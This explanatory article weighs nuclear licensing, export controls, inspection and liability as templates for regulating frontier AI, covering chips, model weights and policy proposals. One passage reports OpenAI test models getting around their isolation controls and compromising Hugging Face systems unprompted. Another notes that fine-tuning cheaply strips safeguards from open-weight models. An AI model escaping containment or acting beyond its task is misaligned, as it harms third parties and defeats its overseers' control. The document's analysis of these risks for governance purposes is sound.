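# Nuclear Controls as a Model for Regulating Advanced AI: Licensing, Export Restrictions, Enforcement and Developer Liability

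## How nuclear technology is controlled and why AI is compared with it

Nuclear law is the set of national statutes and international agreements that governments use to permit civilian nuclear energy, try to keep the same technology out of weapons programmes, and decide in advance who pays for an accident. Most of it dates from the three decades after 1945. Since 2023, legislators, academics and the heads of AI companies have pointed to parts of it as a template for regulating the most capable AI models, which they fear could help someone cause mass harm or escape human control.

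### Fissile material and enrichment

A power reactor and a nuclear bomb both draw their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A material is fissile if it can sustain this reaction even with slow neutrons. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium.

Mined uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and passing it through a series of centrifuges, each of which draws off gas a little richer in the lighter form. Most power reactors use fuel containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Bombs need highly enriched uranium, which Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work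 for AI*, put at above 90 per cent.

Enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach weapons-grade 90 per cent, because a plant has to remove more than four-fifths of the uranium-238 that came with each gram of uranium-235. The same type of centrifuge does the rest. Plutonium poses a similar problem. It forms inside any ordinary reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or a warhead. This is why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), much of the international effort against the spread of nuclear weapons concentrates on enrichment and reprocessing plants. These plants are dual-use because one facility can serve a power station or a bomb, depending on its owner's intentions.

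### The branches of nuclear law

Export control requires a company to get government permission before it sends nuclear goods or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of reactors and nuclear material, the Department of Energy authorises transfers of nuclear technology, and the Commerce Department handles many dual-use goods. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act also requires the receiving country to conclude a peaceful cooperation agreement with the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States did not give even its ally South Korea the advance consent it sought to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel in the agreement that took effect in 2015. The main exporting countries coordinate their rules, including common lists of controlled items, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

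Nobody may build or run a commercial power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can attach conditions to the licence and withdraw it. The country has 94 licensed reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity. No international body issues such licences, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that national regulators can adopt.

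The IAEA is best known for its international inspections. Its inspectors visit power plants, research reactors and other civilian sites in countries without nuclear weapons to check that nobody has moved nuclear material into a military programme. Nuclear lawyers call this system of accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards", but in discussions of AI the word means the protections that a company builds around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

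Liability rules determine who compensates the public after a nuclear accident. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability for each accident. Under the Act, any payment above the cap needs congressional approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The NRC administers the scheme for commercial plants, and the Department of Energy administers it for its own contractors. Many other countries follow either the OECD nuclear agency's Paris Convention or the IAEA's Vienna Convention. Both place legal responsibility on the plant's operator, even if others contributed to the accident, an arrangement known as channelled liability.

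### How the rules came about, 1946 to 1974

The United States first controlled nuclear technology through a state monopoly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissile material and the plants that produced it, and a new Atomic Energy Commission ran the plants. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 so that private companies could own and operate reactors under licence.

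Few companies came forward at first. They feared unlimited claims after a serious accident, and Congress worried that private industry might withdraw from the programme altogether (Department of Energy, 2021). Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which guaranteed a fund for victims and capped what industry could owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the Act's purposes as compensating the public and removing barriers to private investment. Nuclear liability law was therefore used to promote the industry from the start.

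The IAEA was also founded in 1957, to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to ensure that it was not used for military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the agency's inspections a much firmer legal basis. The treaty recognised the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and they agreed to pursue disarmament. Every other member gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian technology.

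India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and for which the United States had provided heavy water. The test showed suppliers that promises of peaceful use gave little protection without common conditions of sale, so they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Also in 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

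### Frontier models, weights and chips

In AI, the object of regulation is the frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. In the United States, the main companies with such models are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers train a model by using powerful computers to process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model's outputs are good. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some lawmakers already treat theft of the weights as a national security matter. The business news outlet PYMNTS reported on a 2026 bill that would require companies to disclose any unauthorised access to them.

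Many developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall the downloaded copies of these open-weight models, and users can modify them, including by removing their protections.

Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialised AI chips. Regulators often measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in FLOP. The supply of chips is unusually concentrated. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. Because of this concentration,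 advocates of controls on computing power see chips as the closest thing AI has to uranium. However, buyers can often use chips in another country over a network, known as remote access, without importing them.

A deployer builds a model into a product or service. A bank that uses OpenAI's technology to run a customer-service assistant on its website is a deployer. OpenAI is both developer and deployer when it offers ChatGPT. If the bank instead downloads an open-weight model, it may never deal with the developer, which complicates both licensing and liability.

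The harms that prompt the nuclear comparison are extreme, and legislators have begun to quantify them. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One of the routes to such harm it lists is a model's contribution to the development or release of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

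### Who drew the comparison, and why

Bill Gates loosely compared AI with nuclear technology in 2019, and in May 2023 the comparison developed into proposals for specific institutions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Congress that a new agency should license the development of large-scale models, Quartz reported. A few days later, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), using "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than a human-level AI. They argued that governments could not wait for an accident before acting, because such systems might threaten human survival, and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA".

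The body the three founders proposed would in some respects have more power than the IAEA. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. It would have authority over any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and tracking chips and electricity use would help to find those projects. Companies could adopt parts of the regime voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then write it into law. Models well below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The founders thought the systems of 2023 posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, so by their reasoning the regime would not cover the products OpenAI was then selling.

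António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Within weeks, Afina and Lewis objected that AI lacks the scarce, detectable materials on which nuclear inspection depends. In 2025, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Hassabis did not explicitly accept the parallel, AI Frontiers noted, but he answered by calling for an international institution and gave the IAEA as his example. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported that he wanted it to operate alongside a shared research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

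By July 2026 Demis Hassabis was looking outside nuclear regulation for a design. He proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Developers would submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of entering the US market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the aviation regulator as a template. Hassabis seems to have used the nuclear comparison mainly to argue that oversight was necessary, without committing himself to nuclear procedures.

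Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado also drew the comparison in November 2026, saying "We regulate nuclear weapons" and citing the rules an aircraft must satisfy before it enters service (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). He argued only that the state has limited dangerous technologies before and should look for equivalent limits on AI. Several legislative proposals from the same year go further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government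 block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both would give the federal government a veto like the one the NRC holds over reactors.

The ATOMIC Act, a July 2026 bill, connects the two fields more literally. It would have the Department of Energy's national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear dangers, such as giving out sensitive nuclear information (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Its premise is that AI might help spread nuclear weapons, which could be true even if nuclear law is a poor model for regulating AI.

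Some officials abroad still use the comparison to argue for international rules. In September 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the UN Security Council that the world must now regulate AI as it once regulated the atom. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) also reported the American reply, in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure.

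### What scholars have used the comparison for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation to give advice on AI. Her main conclusion was that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from nuclear failures, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered radical measures before. Her selection rules somewhat favour this conclusion, because she excluded works that did not engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or made no explicit recommendation for AI. Short polemics against the analogy therefore had little chance of being included.

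She sorted the literature by the problem each work tries to solve. Studies of the early development of a transformative technology examine the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control, and draw mostly warnings from them. Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that secrecy would not hold back rival AI teams for long. Boudreaux and colleagues looked at the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the researchers expect any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead to meet the same response.

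Researchers in international security study how rival states can compete over AI without disaster. Most reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but they often draw on nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is modeled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" bargain. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out.

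The IAEA is the most discussed example in the literature on international institutions and agreements for AI. Most authors who discuss it also stress its limits as a model for AI, including its trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Several therefore focus on chips, which inspectors can see and count.

Domestic safety regulation is the newest of Hatz's four areas and the most closely related to licensing and liability. Research in this area examines the NRC and the aviation regulator as possible models for AI regulation, nuclear liability law as a precedent for compensating victims of an AI catastrophe, and the reporting systems both industries use to learn from accidents and near-misses. Wasil and colleagues propose carrying over the principle of "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show, before proceeding, that certain risks stay below a preset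 limit. Hatz found researchers in this area quite optimistic that AI regulators could build on proven arrangements, provided they adapted them to systems whose inner workings even their developers understand poorly.

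## Checking whether the nuclear comparison holds

Each tool of nuclear control relies on particular features of nuclear technology. Exporters can withhold enrichment equipment because few companies make it. Inspectors can catch a cheating state because uranium leaves traces. If AI shares only some of these features, only some of the tools may suit it. Legislators would therefore learn more from checking each feature separately against chips, model weights and technical knowledge, which differ considerably from one another, than from a single verdict on whether AI resembles nuclear technology.

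How closely AI must resemble nuclear technology depends on how the comparison is used. Hatz distinguishes the direct transfer of a nuclear policy, which requires close similarity, from the looser borrowing of concepts, warnings and bold ideas, which does not. A poor fit can also be instructive. Analysts who find that a nuclear concept suits AI badly can at least describe the difference precisely, and a government planning an "IAEA for AI" needs to know why the IAEA's methods work poorly for software. But looser borrowing does not show that a given nuclear rule would work for AI, so anyone who wants to copy a rule must still show that the two cases are closely similar.

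### A scarce physical input

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, not even a state with blueprints, engineers and money. As Afina and Lewis put it, controlling access to the material physically prevents anyone from building the weapon, and much of the rest of the nuclear control system, from customs checks to inspectors' ledgers, follows from that fact.

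The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Kahn and Horowitz argue in a June 2025 essay for AI Frontiers that it is not close enough, because AI has no excludable input, meaning one whose holders can reliably keep it from others. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. Better algorithms and model designs can also improve performance without more chips, and chips may matter less if the current approach of using enormous amounts of computing stops producing breakthroughs.

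*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite case. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Once an algorithm is published, nobody can be cut off from it, and any number of people can use it at once. The researchers rated the ingredients of AI, by their own judgement, on four properties: how easily a regulator can detect them, deny them to someone and measure them, and how few suppliers there are. Computing power scored high on all four. Algorithms scored low on detection and denial, and trained models scored low on detection and measurement.

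They also compare AI training with uranium enrichment stage by stage. Miners extract ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich it to a low or high level. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both sequences are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. On this account, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because chips process data as centrifuges process uranium.

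*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes instead that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium itself. A bomb contains its uranium, so a country that loses its supply cannot build another. But the chips used to train a model do not become part of it, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Controlling chips therefore lets a government restrict training and very large-scale use, but gives it little control over a finished model.

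Better algorithms also keep lowering the amount of computing power needed for a particular dangerous ability. A bomb designer can use less fissile material too, but only down to a physical minimum. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power developers put into a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more computing power yields better models, but it does not show that a particular ability will always take the same amount.

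Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may influence when an ability spreads and to whom, but cannot determine whether it spreads. Kahn and Horowitz similarly argue that export controls give the controlling country a limited time, which it must use well. Both groups expect chip controls to cause delay, so they disagree about chips less than their conclusions suggest. Sastry and colleagues think the delay is worth building institutions around, while Kahn and Horowitz fear that the nuclear comparison will lead officials to mistake a delay for permanent prevention.

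### Few suppliers

Kahn and Horowitz describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel that lets some countries have nuclear materials for energy and refuses them to countries seeking weapons. A cartel only works if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

On present numbers, the chip industry meets this condition better than the nuclear industry does. Sastry and colleagues report 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, whereas some steps in chip production have only one company. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and by the early 2020s Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for the data-centre processors used in AI. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel named only SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as makers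 of the specialised memory for these processors. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival cannot appear quickly.

Kahn and Horowitz nevertheless consider the concentration temporary, because export controls reward anyone who finds a substitute and Chinese companies could in time reproduce the technology. This disagreement became a public quarrel in 2026, after Dario Amodei, at Davos in January, compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". NDTV reported that Huang called the comparison "lunacy" and said China already had abundant computing power of the relevant type. Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's competes with Chinese developers. If Huang is right about China's computing power, a cartel would be withholding something China already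 has.

Model weights and knowledge have many more potential sources. Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations at the frontier in 2024. That is few for an industry, but many for a group that would have to cooperate to restrict supply, because any one of them can end the others' control over a capability by publishing a comparable model.

### Detectability

International inspection depends on nuclear material being detectable. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and inspectors can find tiny traces of them during a routine visit. The radiation also helps inspectors identify a material, because its emissions correspond to its exact properties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA combines sampling for these traces with accounts of declared material, site visits, remote surveillance and satellite images.

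Chips emit nothing distinctive, so a border scanner that would detect uranium will miss a crate of processors. Chips are much harder to hide in the numbers needed for frontier training, which takes tens of thousands of them and enough power and cooling to run them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find undeclared ones.

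A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are computing. Most data centres also run work unrelated to AI, and an inspector who counts every chip correctly may still not know whether anyone has trained a forbidden model. Inspectors can learn more from enriched uranium, because its enrichment level narrows down what the owner could want it for. Hatz reports, however, that Baker studied nuclear arms control and concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on chips and develop the techniques in advance.

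Governments cannot detect a copy of a model's weights on a private server, because it gives off no signal. Researchers' knowledge is only slightly easier to track, and Sastry and colleagues point out that civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may track people and their ideas.

### Ease of copying

Non-proliferation has survived many leaks of information, starting with Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Sastry and colleagues cite research on past weapons programmes which found that design information alone was often not enough to build a weapon, because the recipient still needed the material. Nuclear regulators could therefore tolerate some failures of secrecy.

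AI regulators have much less room for error. Someone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the huge amount of computing needed to train it. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues concede that releasing weights has no obvious nuclear parallel and threatens any regime based on controlling chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that users can cheaply remove a model's protections by training it a little further. Stolen weights are therefore more like a stolen warhead than a stolen blueprint, except that the thief can copy them and the owner may not notice the theft.

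Research ideas are more like blueprints, because a rival who learns a training method still needs chips and engineers to apply it. But ideas are hard to contain. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Hendrycks and colleagues address the copying problem by adding two layers to chip controls. The first, information security, protects weights and research secrets inside the companies. They concede that keeping out a rival superpower is implausible. It could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign staff, and Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They therefore aim only to keep out terrorists and insiders with ideological motives. The second layer, AI security, puts safeguards around models that the public can use. Developers train a model to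 refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who want sensitive abilities, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

Those protections work only while the developer runs the model, so the authors also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. Their version of non-proliferation therefore relies on secrecy far more than the nuclear original did. They want chips treated like uranium but doubt that nuclear-style licensing suits AI developers, because best practice can change every year.

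### Agreement about the danger

States accept inspectors and give up weapons only if they think the alternative is worse. Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable threat from the start, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki had demonstrated, and that fear of nuclear war was a main reason for founding the IAEA. They cite calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human life. In June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI and worried that speculation about one was drawing attention away from documented harm to minorities and people in developing countries. Newer evidence on whether AI models help people make weapons is directly relevant to their judgement about catastrophic risk.

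This contrast oversimplifies the nuclear history. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich writes that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the spread of the bomb. Drawing on her history of the IAEA, she rejects the story that the shock of 1945 persuaded world leaders to stop it. More than a decade passed before the first international nuclear authority was created, and Eisenhower's proposal for it also served to make nuclear technology acceptable and to assert American leadership. States then adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the tightest ones available.

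Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, attribute the timing of nuclear agreements to the superpowers' interests. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while the United States was ahead, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the bomb's spread. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no comparable AI treaty until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about cooperation on the narrower problem of terrorism. They note that the United States helped Russia secure its loose nuclear material after the Soviet collapse because neither country wanted others to have it.

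By this standard, countries do not yet agree enough for an AI treaty, as Kratsios showed when he rejected global governance of AI at the UN. A domestic licensing law needs only a majority in one legislature and does not require China's agreement.

### Breadth of civilian use

The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is tolerable because most countries lose little by it. They can have reactors without having bombs, and many want neither. Countries give up less by restricting a technology when its civilian uses are narrow.

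Kahn and Horowitz's first objection is that AI is more general than nuclear technology. The most important geopolitical use of fission is a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in nearly every sector. They do not regard AI as a weapon, and they expect most of its military uses to be things like decision support. They accept that a model might give an unskilled person dangerous knowledge, but in 2025 they called that risk uncertain. They also observed that training more physicists makes it easier for a country to build weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees like arms. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, while a single model can help many people at once.

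Klyman and Piliero argue that a clear line separates peaceful from military nuclear activity, because a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. They see no such line between an AI system that helps chemists find drugs and one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Röhrlich argues that the line between peaceful and military nuclear activity was itself negotiated, and that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where it lay. Enrichment and reprocessing plants support her view because they can serve both purposes, as does India's description of its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion. The absence of a natural boundary in AI therefore does not prove that governments cannot agree on one.

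AI regulators would have less to work with than nuclear negotiators did. Nuclear negotiators could argue over enrichment percentages and kilograms of plutonium, which have a known relation to a bomb. AI regulators can measure the compute used to train a model, but this is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls. This would spare most businesses and researchers, but the frontier models still covered are general-purpose products with many millions of legitimate uses.

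### All-or-nothing value

The remaining difference Kahn and Horowitz identify is what a country gains by acquiring the technology. With nuclear weapons, the gain comes from having any at all, since even one old, crude bomb transforms a state's position. They point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, which followed decades of concern about a country that had no bomb. AI is more like the combustion engine or the aircraft carrier, in that its value rises with its performance and simply having some of it does little to set a country apart.

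Non-proliferation policy aims to prevent a definite event, a state's first weapon. Analysts can estimate how close a state is by its "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. AI has no equivalent measure because it improves by degrees. Older models also stay useful. Kahn and Horowitz argue that if freely available models that trail the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controls on the most advanced chips will miss many of the uses that matter.

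They allow for one exception. A breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead and so make AI binary after all, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues put this possibility at the centre of their strategy and compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The two papers disagree largely over this forecast. *Today's AI Threat*, published in 2024 by Stanford's security centre, CISAC, warns that the forecast could itself do harm, because loosely equating AI with nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race.

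Governments can justify domestic safety rules without settling much of this dispute. A model that could help someone spread a lethal virus warrants precautions even if it doesn't change the balance of power between states.

### State or private ownership

The IAEA deals with governments, which are responsible for the nuclear sites on their territory. This made sense in the 1950s, when states held most of the risky technology. But companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which firms produced 51 notable models and governments produced two.

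Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison helpful as a warning about concentrating power in a few individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which worries many members of Congress and most voters. The heads of a few AI companies make release decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, though only if others misuse the models.

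Private ownership is a smaller obstacle for a national regulator, since the NRC already licenses company-owned reactors. Reactor companies entered the industry on the government's terms, however, whereas AI companies had built their products and found customers before anyone proposed a licence. Even so, there are few enough frontier AI companies that a regulator could easily identify them. Klyman and Piliero borrow a solution to the international problem from the Outer Space Treaty, which holds each country responsible for what its companies do in space. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that domestic governance of AI is harder and more urgent than international governance, as it was for nuclear weapons, and should come first.

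### The record of nuclear controls

Nuclear controls have been less effective than critics of the comparison sometimes assume. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of the nine states that have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated with help from illicit supply networks, and left. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq, where inspectors missed a secret programme in the late 1980s. In 2023 they also counted Iran as a case that the agency had helped to contain, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites two years later.

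Opinions differ on how much credit the controls deserve for the small number of nuclear-armed states. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a robust regime with holding the number at nine, but warns that new technologies now help states both hide and detect weapons programmes. Sastry and colleagues give the regime some of the credit for nearly 80 years without an act of nuclear terrorism. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* is more sceptical. It argues that international rules could hinder a country's efforts, but that one willing to accept the sacrifices would, with time and luck, get a bomb, and that the number stayed low mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building one. The question can't be settled by observing what would have happened without the treaty, a limit that several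 of the scholars in Hatz's review acknowledge.

If the nuclear regime succeeded by raising costs, delaying weapons programs and exposing some cheating, then chip smuggling does not by itself discredit AI controls, any more than North Korea's bomb discredits the IAEA. Asterisk's explanation is that the nuclear rules worked partly because most governments did not want the weapon enough to pay for it. That is less encouraging for advocates of AI controls, because hardly any government or large company is reluctant to have better AI, and similar rules would have to hold back much stronger demand.

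Tool by tool, AI meets the conditions for nuclear-style control unevenly.

| Nuclear tool | Property it needs | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of fissile material | A physical input that no weapon can do without | Partly. Frontier training needs many advanced chips, but a finished model runs on far fewer and better algorithms lower the requirement. |
| Coordinated export controls | Few suppliers and no quick substitutes | Yes for the most advanced chips at present. Weights and knowledge have many more sources. |
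| Inspection and accounting | Items that inspectors can find, count and identify | Partly. Large data centres are visible and chips are countable, but what they compute is hard to check. Weights are undetectable. |
| Secrecy about designs | Leaked information that is of little use without the material | No for weights. Partly for research ideas, which still require chips. |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Rival powers that both see a gain in stopping the spread | Not yet, except perhaps for keeping dangerous models from terrorists. |
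| Limits on enrichment and reprocessing | A measurable boundary between civilian and weapons use | No. Training compute is measurable but only a rough guide to danger. |
| Reactor licensing | A known operator under one government's authority | Yes for companies that train frontier models. Much less so for people who modify open-weight ones. |
| Channelled liability | One operator in control of the hazard | Mostly, while the developer runs the model. Doubtful once others hold the weights. |

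## Deciding which AI systems count as dangerous

Nuclear regulators know what they regulate because the law lists the materials and quantities, but there is no equivalent list for AI. Legislators have tried to identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, by test results, by the developer's spending and, most recently, by a proposed official scale of hazards. Some critics would prefer that legislators regulate how people use models instead of the models themselves.

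### Controlling an object or controlling its use

American law restricts some things because of what they are. A company generally needs a licence to possess enriched uranium or plutonium, whatever it plans to do with them, and the security rules tighten as the quantity grows. The NRC's strictest category starts at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kilograms of plutonium. Buyers of commercial explosives need a federal licence or permit. A laboratory must register with the government before keeping Ebola virus or anything else on the federal list of "select agents", and the FBI screens staff who will have access.

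These rules let officials act before anyone misuses the object. They burden few people, because few have a legitimate reason to own it, and they are enforceable because a laboratory can identify it. Common materials are much harder to control this way. Ammonium nitrate is an ordinary fertiliser, but it was the main ingredient of the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. In 2007, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate its sale. The department proposed rules in 2011 but did not complete them.

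Governments leave most general-purpose tools alone and punish harmful uses. Anyone may buy a laptop, but using one to steal from a bank is a crime. When a use is especially risky, regulators add rules for it, such as requiring approval for software that diagnoses disease.

The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates chemicals both by their use and by their type. It bans holding any toxic chemical for a forbidden purpose. It also lists some chemicals in schedules, partly according to how much legitimate use they have. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no legitimate use, is in the most restrictive schedule. Phosgene, a gas weapon of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics, is in the least restrictive. Its producers mainly have to declare large quantities and accept inspections. A legislature could treat AI similarly, leaving ordinary systems under the laws on use and placing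 a small class of models under stricter rules.

### Non-proliferation or resilience

The main argument for controlling the model itself, when it is capable of mass harm, is that rules on its use act too late. Punishing someone for starting an epidemic does not undo it, and the threat of prison may not deter a person who does not expect to survive. The most popular models also have hundreds of millions of users, so rules that depend on users' restraint can fail if only a handful ignore them. The developer, by contrast, is a single company that can add protections before anyone gets access.

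AI systems can cause harm without any misuse by a customer, and a law about customers' conduct would not apply in such cases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one from the company's internal cybersecurity tests, in which its models ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

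Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against non-proliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say it becomes harder to enforce every year because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to keep up. If enforcement succeeded, thousands of products would depend on a few companies' models, and a flaw in one model would spread to every product built on it. A society that relied on keeping models scarce would also be badly prepared if one leaked.

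Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer can build a model that nobody can misuse, because the model often lacks the context needed to recognise misuse. The text of a fraudulent email may be identical to honest marketing. An email provider can better stop the fraud because it can see the sender, the number of recipients and the links. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb attacks and recover from them, whatever tools the attackers used. This requires better-maintained software, stronger email filters and earlier detection of disease outbreaks.

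This argument is most persuasive in cybersecurity. A software company can send a patch to customers worldwide within days, and a model that finds a weakness can often help fix it. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, point out that long-standing security practices exist for the kinds of breaches that AI systems caused in 2026. OpenAI wants defenders to use advanced models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers widely acquire the same abilities, and calls the present a brief "defender's window".

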